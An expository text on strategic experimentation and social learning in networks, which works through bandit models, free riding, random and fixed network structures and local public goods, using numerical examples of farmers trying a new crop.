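# Social learning in unequal networks: exploration, free riding and the spread of information

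## Learning from others and the temptation to let them do the work

Social learning occurs when people revise their beliefs after watching what others do, seeing the results, or talking with them. Economists study it with game theory because people who can learn from others have an interest in what those others try. In the first models of groups experimenting side by side, every participant could see every other. In later models, people drew their contacts at random, on equal terms. Actual networks have a few very well connected people and many with one or two contacts, and researchers increasingly study how that inequality changes who searches for new knowledge and how far the findings spread.

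*Learning About a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2008) studies farmers in southern Ghana who have always grown maize and cassava for the towns and are now thinking about growing pineapple for export. Nobody in the village is sure how much fertilizer pineapple needs, and in the paper's model the harvest comes about thirty weeks after the farmer applies it. From each harvest, the grower and anyone who talks to the grower learn something about how well that amount works. So a farmer can plant now and lose money on any mistakes, or wait and see how the neighbours get on.

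In their study of sunflower growing, *Social networks and technology adoption in Northern Mozambique*, Bandiera and Rasul (2002) reasoned that farmers who know many adopters should be more willing to adopt the crop, because they expect to share information with them. But these farmers also have a reason to wait and let the others find out how well it does.

### The two-armed bandit

The standard model of this choice is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". It has a safe arm, whose payoff the player knows, and a risky arm, whose payoff the player can learn only by pulling it. Players explore when they pull the risky arm to learn what it pays, giving up some immediate payoff, and exploit when they choose whichever arm looks best given what they already know. *Bandit Problems* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2006) surveys the many uses economists have made of this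 trade-off.

*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) sets out a simple version of the problem. The old crop's income counts as zero, and planting the new crop costs c each season. If the new crop suits the land, it pays m with probability λ each season and nothing otherwise. If it does not suit the land, it never pays. One success therefore proves that the crop suits the land, but a failure could be bad luck.

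Suppose c is 1, m is 4 and λ is one half, so that a suitable crop earns a net average of 1 a season. The farmer values a payoff next season at 0.9 of the same payoff now (the discount factor, δ). Before any trial, the farmer believes the crop suits the land with probability one third (the prior belief), and updates this to a posterior belief by Bayes' rule after each trial. A failure changes a belief p to p(1 − λ) / (p(1 − λ) + 1 − p), so the belief falls from 1/3 to 1/5 after one failure and to 1/9 after a second. A success raises it to 1.

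Planting costs 1 and brings in 4 with probability 1/6, so the farmer expects to lose 1/3 this season. A farmer who considered only this season would plant only if they believed the crop had at least a 1/2 chance of being good. But with the same probability of 1/6, the farmer discovers that the crop is good and can grow it every season afterwards. Earning an average of 1 a season from next season on is worth 9 today, so the chance of this discovery is worth 9/6 = 1.5, far more than the expected loss. A trial is worth more than its immediate payoff because the farmer can keep growing the crop after a good result and drop it after a bad one.

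That value shrinks as the belief falls, and at some point it no longer covers the cost. To find the point, Renault and colleagues ask at what belief a lone player is indifferent between giving up for good and making exactly one last trial. The answer is

p* = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ(1 − λ))],

where g is the net average payoff of a good crop. With the numbers above p* is about 0.15. The farmer tries once at 1/3, tries again at 1/5, and stops at 1/9.

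Stopping there is the right decision, even though one time in nine the crop was good after all. Rothschild (1974) brought this point into economics in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, about a seller who does not know how demand responds to price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, trace the formal bandit problem back to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1951 and credit Rothschild with showing that a seller who chooses optimally from a finite set of prices may never learn the true state of demand.

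### Information as a public good

If the farmer has a neighbour with the same kind of land, and each can see the other's harvest, whatever one learns, the other learns too, without giving anything up or taking anything away from the first. This information is a public good. Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016), in *Networks*, class gathering information as a positive externality, meaning an action that benefits people other than the one who decides on it. People tend to do too little of such things because they bear the burden and consider only their own share of the benefit.

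In the example, suppose one trial has already failed and both farmers hold a belief of 1/5. Planting now means an expected loss of 0.6 this season. A farmer who expects the neighbour to plant can wait, see the harvest and have the same information next season without taking that loss. The neighbour can reason the same way. Exploring less because one can observe others' results is free riding, and economists call the resulting fall in a person's own exploration crowding out.

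Free riding also affects the total number of trials. At a belief of 1/9, neither farmer would plant if they were alone. A third trial would lose about 0.78 on average and would succeed with probability 1/18. But a success would now be worth 9 or slightly more to each of the two farmers, so the pair's expected gain from a success is just over 1. That exceeds the loss, so they ought to make the third trial. Renault and colleagues prove that they will not. When the two take turns and see each other's results, every equilibrium (a set of plans that nobody can improve on by changing only their own) has the same number of trials, if all of them fail, as a lone farmer would make. In this example the farmers make two trials, although three would be best for the pair.

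*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) was the first paper to study many players facing the same bandit problem. It identified the free-rider effect and the encouragement effect, which works against it. If my trial may lead others to experiment later, and I will learn from what they do, I have an extra reason to try today.

Their model is hard to solve because good and bad news arrives continuously. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) makes the problem easier by having the good arm pay out in rare lump sums, the first of which shows everybody that the arm is good. The paper gives the examples of health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug, each following the others' trials, and oil companies deciding how much effort to put into an unexplored site.

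Suppose, in their formulas, that a good risky arm pays twice as much on average as the safe one, and that the discount rate equals the rate at which a good arm produces lump sums. A player who ignores the future stops exploring when the believed probability that the arm is good falls to 1/2, and a patient player alone stops at 1/3. Ten players who cooperate should go on until it falls to 1/12. If the ten instead pursue their own interests and all behave alike, their exploration dies away as the belief approaches 1/3, so together they explore no more than one patient player would alone.

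The encouragement effect does not help these players either. Keller and colleagues explain that a player can get the others to explore more only by having a success, and after a success there is nothing left to learn. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in their survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, show that the effect returns when players learn from bad news. If occasional breakdowns reveal that the risky arm is bad, a period without one makes everyone more hopeful, so one player's uneventful trial can persuade the others to join. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models innovators whose discoveries build on a common stock of knowledge, and there too the expectation that others will add to it can offset much of the free riding.

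All of this assumes that people see each other's results, but often they see only what others do. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) treats the two cases separately because an action reveals less than the information behind it. The difference can reverse the conclusion about free riding. When Renault and colleagues let farmers see each other's planting but not each other's harvests, a farmer who keeps planting might be doing so because of an earlier success, which makes the neighbour more hopeful and readier to plant. In equilibria without randomising, the pair then makes at least as many trials as would be best for them jointly, and sometimes more, but never more than twice as many. Unless stated otherwise, a contact here is someone whose results one can see.

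### Who sees whom

The seller in Rothschild's model learns alone, while everyone observes everyone else in the models of Bolton and Harris and of Keller, Rady and Cripps. Most real situations fall between these two cases, and describing them takes a few terms from the study of networks.

A network is a set of agents (people, farms, firms) and the links between them. Two linked agents are neighbours, even if they are physically far apart. An agent's degree is its number of links, and the degree distribution gives the share of agents at each degree. When degrees differ widely, the distribution is heterogeneous. Density is the number of links divided by the number there would be if every agent were linked to every other. A hub is an agent with far more links than most, and clustering is the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be linked to each other.

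Six farmers are enough to show the differences. Put them in a ring, each with a link to the farmer on either side. There are six links, and every degree is 2. Six farmers could have fifteen links, so the density is 6/15, or 0.4. Now rearrange them as a star: one farmer in the middle has a link to each of the other five, who have no links among themselves. The star has five links and a density of one third, not far below the ring. Its degree distribution is quite different, with one farmer at degree 5 and five farmers at degree 1. The one in the middle is a hub. (The star is also the smallest kind of core-periphery network, in which a few core agents have links to everyone and the rest have links only to the core.)

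Neither network has any clustering, since no farmer's neighbours know each other. If two outer farmers in the star get to know each other, the star has six links and the same density as the ring. It also has a little clustering, because those two farmers and the hub form a triangle. The star is still very unequal, so density alone is not enough to describe a network.

Under random matching, chance rather than a fixed position determines whom each agent sees, and everyone faces the same odds before the draw. In *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2022), each agent sees the results of a randomly selected group after the first of two periods, and knows beforehand only how likely each group size is. The main case is the Erdős–Rényi network, where every pair of agents has the same probability of a link.

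If each pair among the six farmers is linked with probability 0.4, the expected degree is 2, the same as in the ring. Each farmer has about an 8 per cent chance of having no contacts and about a 9 per cent chance of having four or more, so random matching does produce unequal degrees. But the farmers must choose whether to plant before they know who will be well connected, so all six face the same problem. In a star, the farmer at the hub knows from the start that they will see five harvests, and each outer farmer knows that they will see one.

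### Discovery, spread and welfare

Whether a kind of network is "good for learning" involves three separate questions. The first is how much the group discovers. Manso and Pourbabaee call this knowledge production, the new information that agents generate through their own exploration. In the farming example, the number of trials measures it. The second is diffusion, or how far and how fast a finding passes from agent to agent along the links. The third is welfare, the payoffs people can expect over time after subtracting the costs of exploring and discounting later gains.

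Adding links to a network can spread news faster but weaken the incentive to produce it. Suppose six farmers are connected in a ring, and links are added until all fifteen possible links are in place. If people pass on what they hear, news that needed three steps to reach the farthest farmer now needs one. But each farmer now has five neighbours to wait for instead of two, so the temptation to leave the planting to someone else is stronger, and the village may end up with less news to spread.

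Welfare does not depend only on how much people discover. In the Keller, Rady and Cripps example, the ten players explore no more in total than one player would, and they take longer to do it. Each is still better off than alone, because each does only part of the experimenting. If all six farmers in a village plant an unsuitable crop in the same season, they produce plenty of information, but most of their losses are unnecessary.

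Economists usually add up or average the payoffs, but some people can be badly off even when the average is good. Suppose the farmers in the star see only their direct neighbours' harvests, and the hub, who can see five, decides to plant nothing. The hub does very well, but each outer farmer pays for a trial and sees no one else's result until the hub acts on what the five have found.

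## The benchmark: exploration when contacts are drawn at random

Most of the two-period model in Manso and Pourbabaee can be solved by hand. The safe arm yields nothing, and the risky arm is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. Agents start out identical, with the same belief π that the risky arm is good. A good risky arm yields 1 with probability β and −α otherwise, while a bad one always yields −α.

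In the village, the two periods are planting seasons. Between them, each farmer sees the results of M randomly drawn others, knowing beforehand only the probability of each value of M. All farmers then decide again whether to plant. A farmer's total payoff is the first season's payoff times 1 − δ plus the second season's times δ, so a larger δ means farmers care more about the future.

Let α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.5. A success earns 1, a failure loses 0.3, good land produces a successful harvest half the time, and the two seasons count equally.

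### When a trial is worth its cost

A farmer with no contacts believes the crop is good with probability 0.4. The chance of a success is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so planting brings in 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.04 on average. The first season has a weight of one half, so the weighted expected loss from the trial is 0.02.

In return, the farmer may find out that the crop is good. Planting a good crop earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 on average, or 0.175 after weighting. The farmer learns this with probability 0.2, so the expected gain is 0.035. That is 0.015 more than the trial costs, so the farmer plants. If the trial fails, the belief falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and the farmer gives up, since in the last season planting pays only if the belief is above α / (β(1 + α)), which is about 0.462.

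Now suppose the farmer has some contacts, all of whom plant in the first season. If one of them succeeds, the farmer will learn that the crop is good without planting. If nobody succeeds, the farmer will not plant again. The farmer's own trial therefore changes the second season only when it succeeds and every contact's trial fails. If the crop is good, M contacts all fail with probability (1 − β)^M. The farmer doesn't know M yet, so has to use the average of this probability over the possible values of M, written E[(1 − β)^M].

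Below a belief of 0.462, then, a farmer who expects everybody else to plant will also plant if

(1 − δ)[α − πβ(1 + α)] < δπβ[β − α(1 − β)] E[(1 − β)^M].

The left side is the expected loss in the first season. The right side is the value of a discovery, multiplied by the chance that the farmer's contacts wouldn't have made it anyway. Solving for π gives the threshold above which everyone explores:

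π̄ = α(1 − δ) / (β[(1 + α)(1 − δ) + δ(β − α(1 − β)) E[(1 − β)^M]]).

With the example's numbers, the threshold is 0.15 / (0.325 + 0.0875 E), where E stands for E[(1 − β)^M]. A farmer without contacts has E = 1, so their threshold is 0.364. Nobody in the village explores below this belief, however many contacts they have, because a farmer who expects no one else to plant is in the same position as one without contacts.

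### More contacts and more uneven contacts

In a large village where every pair has the same small chance of a link (the Erdős–Rényi network), the number of contacts M follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so E[(1 − β)^M] equals e^(−λβ). With two expected contacts this is 0.368 and the threshold is about 0.420. With four it is 0.135 and the threshold is about 0.445. When farmers expect more contacts, it is more likely that one of them will make the discovery, so farmers have to be more confident about the crop before they'll all pay for a trial of their own. As λ grows without limit, the threshold rises towards 0.462, where a trial has to pay for itself in the first season.

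The argument does not depend on the Poisson distribution. Whenever larger numbers of contacts become more likely and smaller ones less likely, E[(1 − β)^M] falls and the threshold rises.

The threshold depends on how the number of contacts varies as well as on its average. If every farmer knows they will have exactly four contacts, E[(1 − β)^M] is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and the threshold is 0.454. If each farmer instead faces an even chance of no contacts or eight, the average is still four, but E[(1 − β)^M] rises to about 0.502 and the threshold drops to 0.407. These farmers explore about as readily as they would if they knew they would have exactly one contact.

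The reason is that the first contact matters much more than the eighth. If the crop is good, the chance that a farmer hears of no success is 1 with no contacts, 0.5 with one, 0.25 with two and 0.004 with eight. Going from four contacts to eight makes little difference to the value of a farmer's own trial, because four already make it nearly redundant, but going from four to none makes a large difference. Since (1 − β)^M is convex in M, its average rises when the distribution of M spreads out around the same mean (a mean-preserving spread). Manso and Pourbabaee prove that such a spread can only lower the threshold or leave it where it is.

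This also explains why the Poisson village with an average of four contacts has a lower threshold than the village where everyone has exactly four. In the Poisson village, a farmer has about a 2 per cent chance of having no contacts and a 7 per cent chance of having only one.

### Some plant and some wait

In the village with two expected contacts, a belief of 0.4 lies between the two thresholds, 0.364 and 0.420. Each farmer would want to plant if nobody else did, but would rather wait if everybody else planted. So in equilibrium some plant and some do not.

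In a pure-strategy equilibrium, a fixed number of farmers plant and the others free ride on them. In the symmetric mixed-strategy equilibrium, every farmer plants with the same probability, which makes each of them indifferent between planting and waiting. In a large village, the share of farmers who plant is the same in both equilibria.

That share follows from the costs and benefits at 0.4. A trial costs 0.02, and the discovery is worth 0.035 if the farmer would not otherwise have heard of it. The two balance when the probability that all of a farmer's contacts would miss a good crop is 0.02 / 0.035, or 4/7. If a share μ of the village plants, a farmer has λμ exploring contacts on average, and the probability that none of them succeeds is e^(−λμβ). Setting this equal to 4/7 gives λμ ≈ 1.12.

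About 56 per cent of the village plants when farmers have two expected contacts, and about 28 per cent when they have four. The expected number of contacts doubles but the share of them who plant halves, so the expected number of exploring contacts stays near 1.12. Crowding out is complete in this range, so each farmer is exactly as likely to hear about a success with four expected contacts as with two.

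The share of villagers who plant also depends on how hopeful they are. With two expected contacts, 8 per cent plant at a belief of 0.37, 23 per cent at 0.38, 38 per cent at 0.39, 56 per cent at 0.40 and 76 per cent at 0.41. Each step of 0.01 adds at least as much as the one before, and just below 0.42 everyone plants.

### When news travels beyond direct contacts

So far, farmers have heard only about their own contacts' harvests, which Manso and Pourbabaee call local observation. Under global observation, contacts also pass on what they have heard, and by the second season each farmer knows the results of everyone they can reach through a chain of links. A group of agents who can all reach each other this way is a connected component of the network.

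Global observation makes free riding more attractive. With the same numbers, the threshold is about 0.443 instead of 0.420 for two expected contacts, and about 0.459 instead of 0.445 for four.

The size of a farmer's component is now what matters, and in an Erdős–Rényi network it changes abruptly when the average number of contacts passes 1. Below 1, a typical chain of acquaintances soon ends, because each person leads to fewer than one new person on average. Even the largest component is then a tiny part of a large network. Above 1, the chains can continue, and one component, called the giant component, contains a fixed share of the population, however large the population is. That share is about 18 per cent when people have an average of 1.1 contacts, 58 per cent at 1.5 and 80 per cent at 2.

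How sharply this affects exploration depends on β. When half of all trials on good land succeed, a farmer who has heard about three or four results learns little more from a trial of their own. Small components can supply that many results, so the threshold climbs fairly smoothly. When successes are very rare, a farmer needs to hear about hundreds of trials before relying on others makes sense, and only a giant component can provide them.

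Manso and Pourbabaee illustrate this case with α = 0.001, β = 0.002 and δ = 0.1, values they consider closer to innovation and entrepreneurship. The threshold can lie anywhere between the belief at which a lone agent would explore and the belief at which the immediate payoff alone justifies a trial. By their formula, it is less than 2 per cent of the way from the first belief to the second at an average of 0.9 contacts, 6 per cent at 1, about 19 per cent at 1.1 and 80 per cent at 2. The threshold is almost flat below an average of 1 contact and rises steeply above it, though it does not jump at that point.

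The threshold moves very little, however. In this example, it goes from about 0.49944 to about 0.49950, so the giant component changes behaviour only if the shared belief falls within that narrow band. The same is true in general. As β approaches zero, the curve bends over a range of average contacts proportional to √β, while the threshold moves by an amount proportional to β^(3/2), which shrinks much faster. One trial with a 1 in 500 chance of success is worth very little if there is only one later period in which to use the discovery. A higher δ widens the band, but the two-period model is more informative about where the change happens than about how much it matters.

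### Does the village gain from extra contacts?

Manso and Pourbabaee measure welfare by the social surplus, the sum of everyone's expected payoffs, and work it out for local observation.

Suppose the village has only two farmers, who will see each other's results with probability p, and the belief is again 0.4. Each wants to plant alongside the other as long as 1 − p/2 is above 4/7, which means p is below 6/7. In that range a higher p is good for both, because they keep planting and are more likely to share a discovery. Their combined surplus rises from 0.03 when p is 0 to 0.06 just before p reaches 6/7.

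When p reaches 6/7, one of them stops planting, if they play pure strategies, and their combined surplus immediately drops to 0.045. A small improvement in communication therefore makes the pair worse off at that point. The surplus recovers only to 0.05 even when p reaches 1 and they are certain to see each other's results.

The farmer who quits loses nothing, because planting and waiting are worth the same to that farmer at the moment of quitting. The other farmer bears the whole loss, since they keep paying for trials but no longer hear about anyone else's. In larger groups too, the surplus drops each time rising connectivity causes another explorer to quit, because the quitter is indifferent but their contacts are worse off. Between these drops, the surplus rises as news spreads more easily among a constant number of explorers. In the paper's example with 16 agents, this produces a sawtooth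 pattern, with the largest drop when the first agent quits.

These drops become negligible in a large village. With an average of two contacts, a farmer who quits lowers the others' combined expected payoff by about 0.029. That is almost as much as one farmer's entire expected payoff, but among a thousand farmers it comes to about 0.00003 each. The next small rise in connectivity offsets this loss.

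The drops do not occur in the mixed-strategy equilibrium, whatever the size of the village. In that equilibrium, the probability of hearing about a success is just high enough to make farmers indifferent between planting and waiting, so it depends on the belief and the payoffs but not on the number of contacts. A farmer who waits gains only by hearing about a success, so the payoff from waiting doesn't depend on the number of contacts either. Since planting is worth the same as waiting, every farmer expects the same payoff at any level of connectivity within this range. In the example, that payoff is 0.03.

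The large village therefore gains from its first contacts but not from further ones. At a belief of 0.4, a farmer's expected payoff is 0.015 with no contacts. It rises with the number of contacts as long as everyone plants, reaches 0.03 when farmers have about 1.12 contacts on average, and stays there as contacts increase further. If the initial belief is above 0.462, everyone plants however many contacts they have, so extra contacts only help to spread the results and never reduce the surplus. In the dynamic model of *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024), however, welfare eventually falls with density.

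### What a planner would choose

Even when the surplus stays flat, the village could do much better with the same contacts. A farmer deciding whether to plant ignores what the trial is worth to others. We can imagine a planner who wants to maximise the total payoff and can tell everyone how often to plant, but knows no more about the crop than they do.

If nobody else is planting, one farmer's trial gives each of the farmer's contacts the same information as the farmer. The planner therefore counts the benefit three times with two expected contacts and five times with four. The planner would want someone to start exploring at a belief of about 0.255 with two contacts and 0.197 with four. Left to themselves, the farmers don't start until 0.364 in either case. At a belief of 0.3 with two contacts, nobody in the village plants, although the planner would want about 30 per cent of farmers to.

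The planner would also want everybody to explore sooner, above a belief of about 0.385 with two contacts and 0.416 with four. The farmers' own thresholds are 0.420 and 0.445. At a belief of 0.4, the large village compares with the optimum as follows:

| | Two expected contacts | Four expected contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Share planting in equilibrium | 56% | 28% |
| Share planting under the planner | 100% | 87% |
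| Payoff per farmer in equilibrium | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Payoff per farmer under the planner | 0.037 | 0.046 |

The planner also explores less as contacts increase, because a better-connected village needs fewer trials to learn the same thing. But this reduction is small, so the village still benefits from the extra links. In equilibrium, farmers cut back so much that the benefit disappears. Manso and Pourbabaee prove that under local observation, the equilibrium probability of exploring is at most the optimal one for any belief low enough that a trial loses money at first.

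When successes are rare, more contacts can lead the planner to want more exploration while the farmers do less. If β is below one half, the belief at which the planner wants everyone to explore falls as contacts increase, because each trial informs more people. It starts to rise only when the average number of contacts passes (1 − 2β) / (β(1 − β)), which is about nine for β = 0.1. The farmers' own threshold rises from the first contact.

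### What the model leaves out

Because farmers choose before they know how many contacts they will have, we cannot use the model to predict which of them will explore. In the pure-strategy equilibrium, some plant and others wait, but any farmer could take either role.

This matters most for the result about uneven contacts. The threshold falls because each farmer fears having no contacts, so the result does not show that unequal networks themselves encourage exploration. Suppose each farmer has an even chance of no contacts or eight, and a belief of 0.42. This is above the threshold of 0.407, so the whole village plants. Now suppose the farmers know in advance which group they are in. Those with no contacts still plant, as they have nobody to rely on. Those with eight can have links only to each other, and if they all behave alike, only about 24 per cent of them plant. The links are the same,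 but the share of farmers exploring falls from 100 per cent to about 62 per cent.

Manso and Pourbabaee leave networks with differently connected agents for future work, along with longer horizons and agents who differ in their preferences or endowments. Perego and Yuksel (2016), for example, had already modeled players with unequal connections who choose between learning from their own experience and searching for what others have learned.

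## Who explores when everyone knows their place

Under random matching, farmers choose without knowing their place in the network. If the network is fixed and everyone knows it, each farmer can consider who their contacts are and whom those contacts can rely on.

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, wrote the standard model of this situation. They treat information as a local public good, which benefits the person who produces it and that person's direct contacts, but nobody further away. Each agent i chooses an effort e_i, such as the number of test plots to plant, and receives

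b(e_i + the total effort of i's neighbours) − c·e_i,

where c is the cost of a unit of effort. The benefit b rises with the amount of information, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. A neighbour's unit is worth exactly as much as one's own.

A farmer with no contacts adds plots until the benefit of one more equals its cost, which happens at the effort e* where b′(e*) = c. A farmer with contacts wants the same total effort, counting the neighbours' plots, so the best reply is to make up any shortfall from e* and to do nothing if there is none. For example, if b(e) = ln(1 + e) and c is one half, e* is 1.

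### Specialists and free riders

Bramoullé and Kranton show that every network has an equilibrium in which some agents, the specialists, each produce e* and everyone else produces nothing. Many networks have only equilibria of this kind. Two specialists cannot be neighbours, because each would cut back and rely on the other. Every non-specialist must have a specialist as a neighbour, or they would start producing.

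In graph theory, a group of agents with no links among themselves is an independent set. It is maximal if every outsider has a link to some member, so nobody else can join without breaking independence. A group can be the specialists in one of these equilibria exactly when it is a maximal independent set of the network.

The star of six farmers has two maximal independent sets, the hub alone and all five outer farmers together. Three outer farmers do not form one, because the other two could still join. If we number the ring's farmers 1 to 6 in order, its maximal independent sets are farmers 1, 3 and 5, farmers 2, 4 and 6, and each of the three pairs on opposite sides, such as 1 and 4. The ring therefore has five specialised equilibria, although all its positions are alike. It also has an equilibrium in which everyone produces a third of a unit.

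These equilibria can differ greatly in welfare. With the numbers above, the star's total payoff is about 3.66 if the hub specialises and 2.76 if the five outer farmers do. In the second case, the hub gets five units of information but wanted only one, and the extra four are worth less to the hub than the effort the others put into producing them. In the ring, three specialists are better than two (about 3.88 against 3.16) because each free rider then benefits from two specialists. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that specialisation is good for society when the specialists together have links to many other agents.

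### Which equilibrium survives a small disturbance

An equilibrium is stable if agents return to it after somebody changes their effort slightly. Suppose farmers 1 and 4 are the specialists in the ring, and farmer 1 does a little less than a full unit. Farmers 2 and 6 each see only farmer 1's results, so both make up the shortfall. Farmer 1 now gets twice the missing amount from them and cuts back further, so the equilibrium is unstable.

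If farmers 1, 3 and 5 are the specialists, each free rider has two units of exploration available and needs one. If farmer 1 explores slightly less, the free riders still have enough, so nobody else reacts and farmer 1 goes back to a full unit. In this model, the stable equilibria are the specialised ones in which every free rider has at least two specialists as neighbours.

In the star, this test rules out the better equilibrium, in which the hub specialises. Each outer farmer then has only one specialist to rely on, so if the hub explores slightly less, all of them start exploring and the hub soon stops. When the outer farmers specialise instead, the hub has far more information than it needs, so small changes do not upset the equilibrium.

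### Why an extra link can do harm

Suppose two separate villages each have a hub and three outer farmers, and only the two hubs explore. Everyone has one unit of information, and the total payoff is about 4.55. If the hubs then get to know each other, they can no longer both specialise in exploring, because each would rather rely on the other.

In the best remaining equilibrium, one hub keeps testing and the other stops. The three outer farmers who relied on the second hub now have to test for themselves. Total effort doubles from two units to four, but the total payoff falls to about 4.46. The hub that stops gains about 1.42, while its three outer farmers lose 0.5 each. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude more generally that welfare can be higher when a network is missing some links.

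### When a neighbour's results are only partly useful

A neighbour's harvest may be less informative than one's own because the soil may differ. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, allow for this by counting a unit of a neighbour's effort as only a fraction s of one's own. If we set e* to 1, an agent's best reply is 1 minus s times the neighbours' total effort, or zero if that is negative.

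In a star with eight outer agents, or leaves, everyone contributes when s is below 1/8. The hub produces (1 − 8s)/(1 − 8s²) and each leaf produces (1 − s)/(1 − 8s²). At s = 0.1, this is about 0.22 for the hub and 0.98 for each leaf. When s is at least 1/8 but less than 1, the only equilibrium is for each leaf to produce 1 and the hub to produce nothing.

The equilibrium in which the hub works alone exists only when s is exactly 1. Suppose s is 0.9 and the hub produces a full unit. Each leaf still wants to add 0.1. The eight leaves' contributions are worth 0.72 to the hub, so it cuts back to 0.28. The leaves respond by raising their effort to about 0.75, and the hub then has no reason to produce anything.

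Bramoullé and colleagues find that the lowest eigenvalue of the network determines whether such chains of reactions die out or grow. For the star, we can assign 2.83 (the square root of 8) to the hub and −1 to each leaf. The neighbours' numbers then add up to −8 for the hub and 2.83 for each leaf. Each sum is −2.83 times the agent's own number, and −2.83 is the network's lowest eigenvalue.

The change that is hardest for the star to absorb is one in which the hub does a little more and the leaves a little less. Once everyone reacts, that change is 2.83s times as large, where 2.83 is the size of the star's lowest eigenvalue. It therefore dies out if 2.83s is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Any network has only one equilibrium if s times the size of its lowest eigenvalue is below 1. If the product is above 1, every stable equilibrium has at least one agent who does nothing. A product below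 1 isn't necessary for a single equilibrium, since the star meets that condition only up to s = 0.35 but has a single equilibrium for every s below 1.

The size of the lowest eigenvalue depends on how two-sided the network is. Suppose six farmers form two groups of three, and each farmer is linked to all three members of the other group and nobody in their own. The lowest eigenvalue is −3. If the same nine links instead form two triangles, with each farmer also linked to one farmer in the other triangle, it is −2. Every farmer has three links in both networks, but when s is 0.4, the first has stable equilibria only where one group does all the testing, while in the second everyone does the same amount, about 0.45. In the triangles, two neighbours who react to the same change are also linked to each other, so they share the adjustment.

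Bramoullé and colleagues apply this to eight firms in two towns. If every firm has a link to the other town, only some firms do research over a range of s. If half of those links are local instead, all the firms do some research over the same range. Bramoullé and colleagues also prove that adding a link never raises the highest total effort possible in equilibrium.

Bervoets and Makihara, in *Public Goods in Networks*, show that when players are otherwise identical, making a free rider keener to contribute reduces total contributions. In the star with eight leaves and s = 0.2, the hub initially produces nothing. If a subsidy doubles the amount of information the hub wants, the hub starts producing about 0.59, each leaf cuts back by about 0.12, and total effort falls from 8 to 7.65.

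### One hub and eight leaves

The two-season planting model allows the same comparison with an explicit cost of exploring and value of discovery. The following calculation is our own, but it uses the payoffs from Manso and Pourbabaee's paper and the same numbers as before (α = 0.3, β = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and a belief of 0.4). The network is a star with one hub and eight leaves, and everyone knows this before the first season.

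As before, a trial costs 0.02 and is worth 0.035 to a farmer who would otherwise hear nothing, so a farmer whose neighbours are all waiting will plant. If one neighbour is planting, the value halves to 0.0175, less than the cost. Farmers therefore plant only if none of their neighbours do, as in the specialised equilibria above. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) includes such "best-shot" games in the same family as the models with continuous effort.

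If nobody randomises, there are two equilibria. Either the hub plants alone or all eight leaves plant and the hub waits.

| Who plants | Trials | Hub's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub alone (equilibrium) | 1 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.295 |
| All eight leaves (equilibrium) | 8 | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0.190 |
| Hub and three leaves (highest total) | 4 | 0.046 | 0.0325 if planting, 0.035 if waiting | 0.318 |

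What people learn depends on who explores as well as how many do. Eight trials, one by each leaf, are almost certain to reveal a good crop, while a single trial misses it half the time. But only the hub sees all eight results, and each leaf sees just its own. A trial by the hub informs nine people, while a trial by a leaf informs two.

The best arrangement is for the hub and three leaves to plant. When the hub plants, a leaf that also plants loses 0.0025 compared with waiting, so no leaf would do so voluntarily. But each leaf's trial gives the hub another chance of a discovery. The third leaf's trial is worth about 0.0044 to the hub and the fourth's only 0.0022, so three is the best number.

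The hub does worst in the equilibrium that is better for the group, and it has good reason to hold out for the other one. Because there are eight leaves, the hub prefers to wait if it thinks each has more than about a 14 per cent chance of planting. A leaf prefers to wait only if it is more than 86 per cent sure that the hub will plant. If the farmers are unsure what the others will do, the leaves are therefore much more likely to end up planting. If the farmers randomise and all the leaves behave alike, in equilibrium each leaf plants with a probability of about 14 per cent and the hub with a probability of 86 per cent. Each farmer's expected payoff is then 0.03, for a total of 0.27.

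At a belief of 0.42, the only equilibrium is for the leaves to plant and the hub to free ride. A leaf now finds it worthwhile to plant even if the hub does too, but the hub still waits because eight other trials make its own nearly worthless to it. The total payoff is about 0.259, less than the 0.295 the group could reach at a belief of 0.40 if the hub planted alone, so greater optimism can leave the group worse off.

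At 0.42, the highest possible total is about 0.393, reached when all nine plant. The total falls short of this only because the hub doesn't plant. If it did, the hub would be 0.0135 worse off and the eight leaves together would be about 0.147 better off.

### When people choose their contacts

The hub can free ride on the leaves because the links are already there. In Galeotti and Goyal's *The Law of the Few* (2010), people choose their links as well as their effort. Anyone can form a link with anyone else by giving up k of their payoff, and each then sees what the other has found out. Payoffs are otherwise the same as in Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 model, and each person still wants a total of e* units.

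If a link costs more than gathering all the information oneself (k > c·e*), nobody forms links. Galeotti and Goyal prove that if it costs less, a few hubs produce all the information in every strict equilibrium, where each agent would lose by changing plans. Everybody else produces nothing and pays for a link to each hub.

The proof starts from a link that someone is willing to pay for. The producer at the other end must supply information that would cost more than k to find on one's own. This is true for everyone, so everyone links to that producer. The producers therefore all see each other's results, and together they produce exactly e*. Each producer whom others pay to reach must supply more than k/c units of that total, so there can be only a few of them.

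With e* = 1 and c = 0.5, there is only one hub if a link costs 0.3. If a link costs 0.1, there are at most six hubs, however large the group is. The share of people who gather information therefore shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

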